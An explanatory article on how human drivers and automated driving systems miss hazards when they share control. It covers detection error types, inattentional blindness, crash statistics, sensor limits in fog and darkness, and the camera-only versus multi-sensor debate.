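# Perception Failures of People and Machines as a Source of Injury When They Share Control

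## What shared control is, and what counts as a perception failure

A person and an automated system share control when they both operate the same car, aircraft or robot. Either can fail to detect a danger. For example, a car may be steering itself along a country road in fog, with a person at the wheel, while another vehicle is stopped in the lane ahead. The person may see its tail lights in time, the car's cameras and software may detect it, both may happen, or neither. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on which of them, if either, detects the vehicle, and on which controls the brakes at that moment.

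Crashes much like this have happened. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists nine involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. The inquiry began in October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, NHTSA wrote, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes, and in those FSD either did not detect that its view had degraded or alerted the driver too late to react. Each time, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Nine crashes among some 2.4 million equipped vehicles show how such a failure unfolds but are weak evidence of how often it happens, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden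 others.

In shared control, a perception failure occurs when a person or machine misses something that matters for acting safely, notices it too late, mistakes it for something else, or reports something that is not there.

### Ways of sharing control

*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the basic vocabulary of shared control to work on undersea robots by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. They distinguished sharing control, where the human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns.

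George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built shared and traded control into one driving simulator. In the shared version, the driver and the automation turned the same steering wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's push. In the traded version, the automation steered alone until the driver applied a slight torque (0.2 newton metres), which removed all of the automation's control. It began to regain control only after the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated run, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist and gave no warning, as if the system had not detected the rider. The 24 drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring drivers' control, so the study cannot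 settle which version is safer.

Another arrangement is supervision, in which one party does the work and the other watches, ready to step in. In a car the supervisor is usually the person, and a supervisor who takes the wheel has traded control, in Sheridan and Verplank's terms. Automatic emergency braking reverses these roles. The person drives, and the system applies the brakes by itself when its software calculates that a collision is imminent.

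Abbink and colleagues reserve the term "shared control" for simultaneous action and exclude taking turns, though they grant that no single definition holds across fields. The wider sense, which includes taking turns, is more useful here because the safety disputes concern both arrangements. They argue that trading control works well when the person has ample time to get back into the task, because the person can safely attend to something else until then. Acting together, they say, should help most where conditions can change quickly in ways the designers did not plan for. They admit that solid evidence for the second claim was lacking, partly because researchers had tended to test such systems in self-confirming ways.

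### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale for describing automation in cars runs from 0 to 5 and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The levels most relevant here differ in who must watch the road and who must respond if something goes wrong.

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. George and colleagues note that most systems on sale are Level 2, and Tesla labels FSD as Level 2. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving under set conditions. The person may stop watching but must respond when the system asks, and the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. At Level 4, high automation, the system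 drives within set limits and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so no person is needed as a fallback. The designers may block a passenger from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. A Level 4 car can operate without a driver, either empty or carrying only passengers, but it may also have a driver's seat for someone who drives before switching the system on and after switching it off.

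The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well they perform them. A driver who fails to supervise a Level 2 system is still its driver. SAE International expects such a system to have only a limited ability to recognise and respond to events, and does not count a temporary lapse caused by a design limitation as a system failure. A Level 2 car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle in fog may therefore be working as designed. Emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

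### The steps of perception

A driving system goes through several steps before it brakes for a stopped vehicle, and it can miss the vehicle at any of them. The first step is sensing, in which a camera collects light, a radar collects radio echoes, and a lidar collects reflections of its own laser pulses. Detecting means deciding that some pattern in those signals is an object. Classifying means identifying what kind of object it is, such as a car, cyclist or plastic bag. Tracking links one sighting to the next to work out the object's speed and direction. Predicting extends that motion a few seconds into the future. People do something comparable, mostly without being aware of separate steps.

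Errors early in the series cause errors later. If the software has the speed wrong, it will also mispredict the motion and keep the wrong distance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) estimates that safety violations typically result from errors of about one metre in position, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane, or about three metres per second in speed, the typical difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. A brief gap in tracking can also cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in simulated highway driving, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3 percent of runs, because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared.

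### Kinds of detection error

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real hazard that goes unreported. A false detection, or false positive, is a reported hazard that does not exist; *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses the word "ghost" for such an object. A late detection is correct but leaves little or no time to brake or steer. A mistaken detection picks up a real object but gets its type, position or speed wrong.

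Mistaken detections are hard to classify because their effect depends on the direction of the mistake. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts them by consequence. If the software reports the stopped vehicle as moving at a steady 50 km/h, the road looks safe when it isn't, and the car may fail to brake, as it would after a miss. An error that makes a safe road look dangerous acts like a false detection and may cause needless braking. How errors are counted is also partly a matter of convention. A vehicle reported far from its true position can count as a miss where it actually is and a false detection where it was reported. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that the common scoring methods all need a threshold, fixed in advance, for what counts as a correct detection.

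It is partly true that misses are dangerous and false detections merely annoying. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on recorded drives and calculated how each error would have affected the car's driving. They score a false detection by the total speed the car would lose and a miss by the hardest braking it would require at any moment. In one recording, the software detected a nonexistent object some 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The car was travelling at about 29 km/h, and the needless braking would have slowed it by a total of about 26 km/h, though the braking would never have been severe. In another, the software missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. That miss would have required braking at 2.4 metres per second squared, roughly a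 quarter of the braking in an emergency stop.

But phantoms can also cause collisions. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and corrupted the information reaching the car's controls in about half of them. Missed detections, delayed information and phantom objects each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The test was narrow, covering one simulated intersection, but it is enough to show that false detections can do more than waste time.

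A raw error count is a poor guide to danger, because most errors of either kind matter little. *The missing link* (2021) observes that the same miss may be hazardous close to the car and harmless far away. Kaul and colleagues found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error.

### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Designers can make a detector miss fewer objects, but it may then report more that aren't there. The software typically gives each candidate object a score for how strongly the signals suggest that something is there, and reports those that score above a cut-off the designers choose. In clear air a stopped car scores high and an empty road scores low, so almost any cut-off will separate them. In fog, the outline of a car may score no higher than a thick bank of mist. A cut-off low enough to report the car will then also report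 the mist, and raising it to exclude the mist will exclude the car too.

A better sensor or better training can reduce both missed objects and false detections by separating the scores of real objects from those of phantoms. Moving the cut-off on the same detector reduces one error but increases the other. Waiting for a second or third look before reporting an object filters out brief phantoms but delays real detections. Human drivers face a similar trade-off. A driver who brakes for every dark patch in the fog will hit fewer stopped cars but will also surprise many of the drivers behind.

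### Four cases

With two parties looking at the same road, the fog scene has four possible versions.

| Who detects the stopped vehicle in time | What it takes to avoid the collision |
|---|---|
| Both | Whoever has control brakes or steers |
| Only the person | The person is already driving, or can take over in time |
| Only the machine | The machine is already driving, or can brake or warn the person in time |
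| Neither | Nothing either party does on purpose; only luck or someone else's action helps |

In the two middle cases, only one party could prevent the crash, so the outcome depends on which party has control. If the wrong party has control and the car hits the stopped vehicle, the result is an avoidable collision, because the other party would have prevented it. The last case is a joint failure, in which no assignment of control between the two would prevent the crash.

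The outcome of the same case can also depend on how control is divided. If only the person sees the stopped vehicle, under partial automation they can brake and are expected to. In a driverless car that bars passengers from taking over, seeing it may not help.

*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) uses a similar division in simulations of fog and blocked sensors, where one, both or neither of the parties has impaired sensing. Impairment differs slightly from failure, because a driver in fog is more likely to miss the stopped vehicle but may still see it. Two impaired parties therefore do not always produce a joint failure.

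### How bad a failure can be

According to Fuchs and colleagues, the consequences of a perception failure range from reduced performance to injury or death. The mildest is lost time, as when a car slows for an obstacle that isn't there. Next comes property damage, from a crumpled bumper to a car beyond repair, followed by minor injuries such as bruises and cuts, serious injuries that need hospital treatment or leave lasting disability, and death. NHTSA's tally of the nine FSD crashes records one injury and one death, so most of the crashes, as far as the reports show, caused only property damage.

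The same type of error can fall at different points on this scale. Failing to detect a stopped vehicle may only break a headlamp at walking pace but can kill someone at motorway speed, because the severity of the harm depends largely on the speed at impact. The harm can also fall on someone who was not sharing control, such as the pedestrian who died in the FSD investigation.

Designers and researchers disagree about which division of control would leave the fewest people hurt. Some want the person and the machine to back each other up, so that a hazard does harm only if both miss it. Others would build the machine to handle every situation within its limits, including its own failures, without relying on a person. A third proposal is a delegation manager, a separate program that gives control to whichever party is more likely to perceive the hazard. It follows a delegation policy, which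 is a rule for who has control in each situation.

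## Why people fail to see hazards

A driver who hits a stopped vehicle may never have looked at it. Many drivers look straight at a hazard without noticing it, and others notice the vehicle but think it is moving. Darkness, glare, fog, alcohol, fatigue and age can make any of these mistakes more likely.

### Looking away

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at. A driver reading a phone sees the road as a blur at the edge of view, if at all. NHTSA warns drivers that sending or reading a text takes their eyes off the road for five seconds, long enough at 55 mph (89 km/h) to travel the length of a football field. Five seconds is a round figure for a public campaign, and much shorter glances can also be dangerous.

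Looking away from the road can slow a driver's response to a hazard even after the driver looks back. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a simulator experiment that Horrey and Wickens published in 2007. People drove manually and sometimes looked at something inside the car. Hazards were rare, and each began after the driver looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would occur. After in-car glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and sometimes collided.

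In the simulator, longer glances away from the road cut the average time drivers had left to brake or steer from about a second to half a second, although nothing had happened while they were looking away. They may have needed a moment to work out again what the traffic was doing. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend glances of no more than 2 seconds, so a device can meet the guidelines and still draw glances as long as those that preceded the simulator collisions.

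The risk of looking away from the road also depends on timing. A two-second glance away usually has no consequences on an empty road, but it can end in a crash if the car ahead brakes during it.

### Looking without noticing

After some collisions, drivers insist that they looked at the spot where the pedestrian or motorcyclist was but didn't see anyone. Road-safety researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, review the research and conclude that poor eyesight does not explain them. Driving experience doesn't seem to prevent them either.

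People with normal sight can fail to notice something clearly visible, usually because they are attending to something else and don't expect it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing a ball and count one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into the game, pounds her chest and leaves. About half of the viewers failed to report the gorilla.

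Wolfe and colleagues explain such errors by the limits of ordinary vision. The eyes typically rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, and people can recognise objects only in a limited area around it. If that area contains 17 letters, a person can identify at most 8 to 12 of them before the eyes move. The brain also needs time to gather evidence about each object it selects, and it drops the object if recognition takes too long. An unexpected object needs more evidence than one the person is looking for, so it is more likely to go unrecognised. This account rests largely on laboratory searches for letters and pictures, but it fits what drivers report. A driver checking for cars at a junction may look towards a cyclist, then look away before recognising the cyclist.

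People who say they did not notice a hazard may still have seen some of it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who deny noticing anything unusual can still do better than chance when they guess an unexpected object's colour or location. Some of them may have seen a little and been reluctant to say so. Some drivers may also see a motorcycle and then forget it. In each case the driver fails to avoid the motorcycle, and an interview after the crash cannot easily establish whether the driver missed it, forgot it or was reluctant to report it.

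### Expectation

Drivers are better at noticing what they often meet. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) put 40 adults in a driving simulator and asked them to report every bus and motorcycle. Half met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met many buses and few motorcycles. Drivers were slower to detect whichever vehicle was rare.

The same thing happens with hazards in general. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people third-of-a-second clips from real dashboard cameras. The clips with a hazard ended just before the driver visibly reacted, so viewers could not use the braking as a cue. After each clip, viewers pressed a key to report whether they had seen anything that would require a response, and then learned whether they were right.

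In the first experiment, 16 people each did the task twice. They missed 18 percent of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 40 percent when only 4 percent of the clips did. Their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent, while their ability to tell hazardous clips from safe ones hardly changed. They were less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare, much as a detector reports fewer objects when its designers raise the cut-off.

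A later experiment with 32 people used even rarer hazards. Viewers missed 37 percent of the hazards when they appeared in 10 percent of clips, and 57 percent when they appeared in 1 percent. Kosovicheva and colleagues had warned half of these viewers that people tend to overlook rare events and told them to guard against it, but the warning made no significant difference.

That 57 percent is not an estimate of how often drivers miss hazards on the road, because each viewer in the 1 percent condition saw only five hazards, each for a third of a second, whereas a driver often has several seconds. The effect of rarity also depended on feedback. When viewers weren't told after each clip whether they were right, they missed 27 percent of rare hazards and 24 percent of common ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers get some feedback when they brake for something and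 then find they didn't need to, but far less regularly than the viewers did.

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* compared clips by how dangerous viewers had rated them. People reported the more dangerous events more often, but when hazards were rare, they reported fewer at every level of danger, including the highest.

### Why a stopped vehicle is hard to recognise

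On an open motorway, drivers expect the vehicle ahead to be moving. To realise that it has stopped, they may have to rely on looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as it gets closer.

A little geometry shows why that cue comes late. A vehicle of width *W* at distance *D* covers an angle of about *W/D* in the driver's view, measured in radians. If the driver is closing in on it at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about *Wv/D²*. Halving the distance therefore doubles the size of the image but quadruples its rate of growth. For a stationary car 1.8 metres wide and a driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the numbers are:

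| Time to collision | Distance | Width of the image | Growth of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 240 m | 0.4° | 0.05° per second |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 0.9° | 0.2° per second |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 1.7° | 0.9° per second |
| 1 second | 30 m | 3.4° | 3.4° per second |

A driver travelling at about 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 100 metres to stop. At that distance, the image of a stopped car ahead grows by only about 0.3 degrees per second. The driver must also distinguish a stopped car from a slow one. At 120 metres, the image of a car travelling at 72 km/h grows a third as fast as that of a stopped car. Both rates are small, and by the time the growth is unmistakable, the driver is too close to stop.

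As a driver approaches a car, its image grows, an effect called looming. In principle, the image's width divided by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, whatever the distance and speed. But such small changes are hard to perceive early enough, especially at night, when the driver may see little more than two tail lights slowly moving apart. One night in 2024, a driver using Ford's hands-free partial automation hit a stationary car on a Texas motorway. The NTSB judged that looming would have been the main sign that the car was stationary, though it also found that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

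### Darkness, glare and fog

In dim light, the eye relies more on cells that are sensitive but give a coarse image with little colour. Fine detail and faint contrasts disappear, so a pedestrian in dark clothes may blend into the road until the headlights reach them. Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights scatters inside the eye and spreads a haze over the scene. Fog scatters light before it gets to the eye, which makes distant objects fade into the background. In all three conditions, a driver may still see the lane markings well enough to steer comfortably, and so may not slow down.

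Crash records are a poor guide to how much glare and bad weather matter. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises a national survey in which investigators usually gave one immediate reason for each crash. Out of about 2.2 million crashes, they named glare in an estimated 9,000 and fog, rain or snow in 2,000. The margin of error for the glare estimate is almost as large as the estimate. If a driver overlooked a car because of glare, investigators could also have recorded the reason as the driver's failure to recognise a hazard, which would leave the crash out of the glare total.

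Comparing day and night cannot answer the question either, because night-time drivers differ in other ways. Among drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 31 percent were over the usual US alcohol limit at night and 10 percent during the day, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026).

### Alcohol, fatigue and age

Alcohol slows reactions and makes it harder to attend to several things at once, so a drunk driver may follow the car ahead and miss the pedestrian stepping out beside it. Alcohol also affects judgement and steering, so not every drunk-driving crash begins with a perception failure. A tired driver's attention lapses and responses slow while their eyes are still open. They may then close their eyes for a few seconds, which has the same result as looking away.

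Older people tend to need more light and more time to see hazards. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, researchers adjusted the length of road clips until viewers detected hazards with 80 percent accuracy. Younger viewers needed about 250 milliseconds and older viewers about 450. A car at motorway speed would travel 6 metres in that extra time. Older drivers may make up for some of the delay through their habits, and they are less often drunk. In 2024, 7 percent of drivers aged 75 or over in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit, compared with 28 percent of those aged 21 to 24.

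### How many crashes involve distraction or impairment

NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) counts 3,208 people killed in crashes involving a distracted driver, or 8 percent of all US road deaths that year. It estimates that another 315,167 were injured. These figures depend on police reports, and some states' report forms have no separate field for distraction. Officers who arrive after a crash also can't be sure where the driver was looking.

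Police reports probably miss most phone use in fatal crashes. NHTSA lists 406 of the 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 as using a phone, or 0.7 percent. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) found that 4.5 percent of drivers on the road that year were visibly manipulating a handheld device, up from 3.0 percent in 2023. The two figures don't cover the same roads or moments, but taken at face value they would mean that phone users are unusually unlikely to have a fatal crash, which is much less plausible than underreporting.

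Naturalistic driving studies avoid some of this problem by recording ordinary people with cameras in their cars. NHTSA has used one to estimate that distraction was involved in 29 percent of all US crashes in 2019 and in 10,546 deaths, about three times the yearly toll in police reports. This estimate is a better measure of how often distraction precedes a crash, but it doesn't measure how much distraction raises the risk. If drivers were distracted 29 percent of the time anyway, the same share of crashes would imply no added risk. Measuring the added risk requires comparing the moments before crashes with ordinary driving.

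The gap is wider for drowsiness. NHTSA attributes about 800 deaths a year to drowsy driving, or 1 to 2 percent of traffic deaths. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) estimates that 17.6 percent of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver, using a statistical model built from a sample of in-depth crash investigations. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, calls that probably the best estimate available in its *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026). An earlier naturalistic study, described in Claims Journal's *Drowsy Driving-Related Crashes Occur More Frequently Than Statistics Indicate* (2018), measured how much of the time drivers' eyes were closed in the three minutes before a crash and found drowsiness in 9.5 percent of crashes of all kinds.

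Alcohol leaves physical evidence, and NHTSA statistically estimates a driver's blood alcohol level where no test result exists. By its count, 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver over the limit, 30 percent of all road deaths. NHTSA cautions that this does not mean alcohol caused each crash. The shares for alcohol, drowsiness and distraction also cannot be added, since one driver may be drunk, tired and looking at a phone.

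### The 94 percent figure

For years, NHTSA stated that human error caused 94 percent of serious crashes, and its website used the figure in a section on the safety potential of automated vehicles. The survey that produced the figure does not show that machines would prevent nearly all crashes.

The source is the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which also produced the glare and fog estimates. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, before smartphones were common. For each crash they recorded a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned this reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

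The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain. If a driver on a fast road glances at a phone and hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a badly parked van, investigators might assign the critical reason to the driver, though a lower speed limit or a clear view of the kerb might also have prevented the crash. NHTSA wrote that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for internet law, had raised the same caveats about an earlier version of the claim, which put the figure at 93 percent.

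NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called NHTSA's continued use of the 94 percent statistic on serious crashes "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Safety advocates objected that the statistic gave officials an excuse to neglect improving roads and vehicles. Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reports that NHTSA removed it from its materials days after Homendy criticised it to the Associated Press.

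Even among the driver errors, fewer than half were failures of perception. Recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction and not looking properly, made up 41 percent of these errors, or about 39 percent of all crashes. Another 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, and 11 percent were errors in handling the car. Sleep and similar lapses accounted for 7 percent.

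The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reexamined more than 5,000 of the case files to estimate how many crashes better perception alone could prevent. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) assumes that every vehicle drives itself, perceives better than people and never gets drunk or falls asleep, but otherwise takes the same risks as a human driver. Crashes that involved only perception errors made up 23 percent of the total, and those involving an incapacitated driver another 10 percent, so under these assumptions automation would prevent about a third of crashes.

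Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, replied that the cars would prevent about 72 percent of crashes (Claims Journal, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, 2020). Its estimate also counts crashes that better driving decisions and manoeuvres would avoid. The two figures are compatible because a car that sees better but speeds like a person might prevent a third of crashes, and might prevent many more if it also drove more cautiously.

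The survey cannot show how many new crashes machines would cause, because it includes only crashes. It leaves out the hazards that drivers noticed and avoided, which a machine would have to handle at least as well as they did. IIHS notes that even the estimate of one third would require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned.

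## Why machine perception fails

An automated car doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, but fog, darkness and dirt can weaken the signals its sensors receive. Even when the signals are good, its software can misinterpret them, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. That is enough to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but a single image does not record distance. Software has to work it out from an object's apparent size, its movement between frames, or the difference between two cameras' views.

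Lidar measures distance directly, usually by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. Neighbouring pulses get farther apart as they travel. If they leave at angles 0.2 degrees apart, they land 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so each sweep puts about five points on the back of a car and one or two on a pedestrian.

Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, because movement changes the frequency of the echo. Its picture is usually much coarser than that of a camera or lidar.

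Darkness mainly affects cameras, since lidar and radar send out their own signals. A low sun or oncoming headlights can also wash out part of a camera's image, much as they dazzle a driver.

Fog affects both cameras and lidar because its droplets, typically several micrometres across, are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and lidar's infrared pulses and scatter both. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass the droplets almost undisturbed. If people can see for *V* metres in a fog, the share of light that travels *d* metres without being scattered is roughly *e*^(−3*d*/*V*). With visibility of 100 metres, about 22 percent of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches a camera directly. A lidar pulse has to cross the same fog twice, so only about 5 percent of the usual signal returns. The droplets also scatter some of the pulse straight back to the lidar, which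 can produce false points.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how water or dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal, and how echoes off nearby surfaces create "ghost" objects. Mud and ice can also block a lidar's window or a camera's lens. Nascimento and colleagues describe a case in which an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the software that stitches together a view of the surroundings showed a giant fly blocking the way.

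Better sensors cannot solve every visibility problem. If a child stands behind a parked van, an approaching car's cameras and lidar receive no signal from the child, and its radar usually receives little. All the car can do is slow down where someone might step out.

### Why radar often ignores stopped vehicles

A radar on a moving car picks up echoes from signs, bridges, crash barriers and manhole covers. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle *θ* from its direction of travel approaches at *v* cos *θ*. A bridge and a stopped car directly ahead therefore both approach at the car's own speed.

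Software can use this pattern to separate moving objects from stationary ones. In a design guide for its radar chips, Texas Instruments (2021) describes a program that does this and passes only the moving points to the tracking software, so the tracker would never receive the points from a stopped car.

Designers accept this because a coarse radar cannot easily tell which stationary objects are in the way. If it can only separate directions 2 degrees apart, two objects at 100 metres blur together when they are less than 3.5 metres apart, about the width of a lane. Many older radars also measure height poorly. NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence* explains that traditional processing often cannot distinguish a broken-down car from a railing or an overpass. A car that braked for every stationary echo would therefore brake for overpasses it could safely drive under. NVIDIA was promoting its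 own neural network as a remedy, but the problem follows from the geometry.

Giving less weight to radar echoes from stationary objects prevents false alarms, but it also makes the system miss some stopped vehicles. Newer radars that measure height can distinguish a car from a bridge more reliably, so their designers have less reason to discount stationary echoes.

### Losses at night and in bad weather

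Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera-based detectors on 12,424 pictures of roads in clear daylight, then tested them on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The table gives the range of losses across the five detectors, compared with their scores in clear daylight.

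| Condition | Loss for cars, buses, trucks and people together | Loss for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The detector with the best daytime score found 55 percent of the people in the daylight pictures and 36 percent of the people in the night pictures. The combined night figure is less reliable than it appears because it gives each type of object equal weight, and the night pictures contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses.

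The experiment is better evidence of how badly a detector can do in conditions missing from its training than of the losses to expect in cars on sale. The detectors had never trained on a night scene, and a carmaker would include many. The test pictures also came from a different collection, so differences in streets and cameras may account for some of the losses.

The small loss in fog is also a poor guide to fog in general. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) tested camera and radar models on recordings of fog and light snow, neither of which had been in their training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the camera model scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar models stayed above 0.44. The two studies used different software and recordings, and thin mist that leaves nearby cars visible is a much easier test than fog that hides the road.

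Lidar also loses accuracy in fog and snow. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on a large set of recordings from real roads. One lidar detector's average precision for cars was 81.8 out of 100 in normal weather, 48.8 in fog and 37.2 in heavy snow. The paper's own radar detector scored 60.7, 85.4 and 67.6 in the same conditions.

Leitgeb and colleagues attribute radar's higher scores in bad weather to differences in where the labelled cars were in each set of recordings. Fog itself doesn't improve radar, so the comparison overstates how well radar works in bad weather. Some of the researchers work for Infineon, which makes radar chips. Even so, their results show a serious weakness, because the radar detector scored only 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. Both reflect radio waves weakly, and there were few of them in the recordings.

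Simulations can favour radar even more. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds simulated weather to the camera and lidar data but not to the radar data, because no validated model of radar's losses was available. Such a test can measure how much an unimpaired radar helps the other sensors, but not what happens when the radar degrades too.

### How combining sensors helps and harms

Fog, darkness and glare affect each sensor differently, so many designers combine data from several, which is called sensor fusion. A camera can identify an object as a car while lidar measures its distance and radar measures its speed.

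Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured the benefit of adding lidar on the same road recordings that Leitgeb and colleagues used. Adding it to one detector that combined camera and radar raised average precision for cars from 41.5 to 66.4 across all weather. Lidar also helped in normal weather, where average precision rose from 39.9 to 71.1.

Adding a sensor can make detection worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to two detectors that combined lidar and radar. When snow, rain or fog completely covered the camera's view, the first detector's score fell from 59.0 to 55.6. The other's fell from 38.8 to between 25 and 31, depending on how they trained it. The useless image had corrupted good data from the other sensors. Park and colleagues then trained the software to estimate which parts of each image were reliable and to discount the rest. That brought the scores back to 59.0 and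 38.4, about the same as without a camera.

Fusion also fails when the sensors are misaligned. If vibration or heat turns a camera by one degree, an object 60 metres away appears about a metre to one side of where the lidar places it. The software may then report two objects, or one in the wrong place. In intersection simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, errors in the angle at which the car perceived other vehicles significantly raised the odds of a collision.

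Possenti and colleagues also point out that fusion can hide a failing sensor. If lidar and radar make up for a deteriorating camera, the car may keep driving normally, and nobody learns that it has lost a backup.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras, lidar and radar.

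Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight, so good enough software should be able to drive with cameras. He also argues that extra sensors can reduce safety, because software has to decide which to trust when they disagree. The commercial argument is that cameras are cheap, so a company can fit them to millions of cars and use the recordings for training.

Supporters of combining cameras with lidar and radar reply that people drive badly in the dark, in glare and in fog, and that a machine with the same limits would crash for some of the same reasons. Lidar and radar measure distance without inferring it from an image, and neither needs daylight. The federal inquiry into how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility concerns the conditions in which these supporters expect cameras to fail.

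The measurements so far favour using several sensors, especially in poor visibility, provided that the software can recognise when one is unreliable. Musk is right that adding sensors does not automatically improve perception, as the experiment with covered cameras showed. But there the cameras made perception worse, and the remedy was to discount them, which a car with only cameras cannot do.

Research detection scores do not show how much safer such cars are, because they do not measure crash rates and because research detectors train on thousands of pictures, whereas Tesla can draw on recordings from a huge fleet. Settling the dispute would require crash rates for both kinds of car on similar roads, in similar weather and with similar supervision.

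### When the software misinterprets a good signal

Detection software learns from labelled examples, and it does worst on things that were rare or absent among them. A driver who has never seen an overturned lorry will still recognise it as an obstacle, but a detector trained only on upright lorries may not report it. Lidar helps because it can show that something solid is in the road even if the software cannot classify it.

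An object can also blend into its background. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier partial-automation system, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Musk added that the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead signs. A lorry crossing at right angles moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so radar can register it as stationary. The NTSB's investigation found that the system had not been designed to detect crossing traffic.

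Small changes in appearance can cause mistakes too. Researchers have shown that a few stickers on a stop sign can make image software classify it as a different sign. Most such experiments test a single piece of software. A car that checks many frames and has a map of stop sign locations would be less likely to make this mistake.

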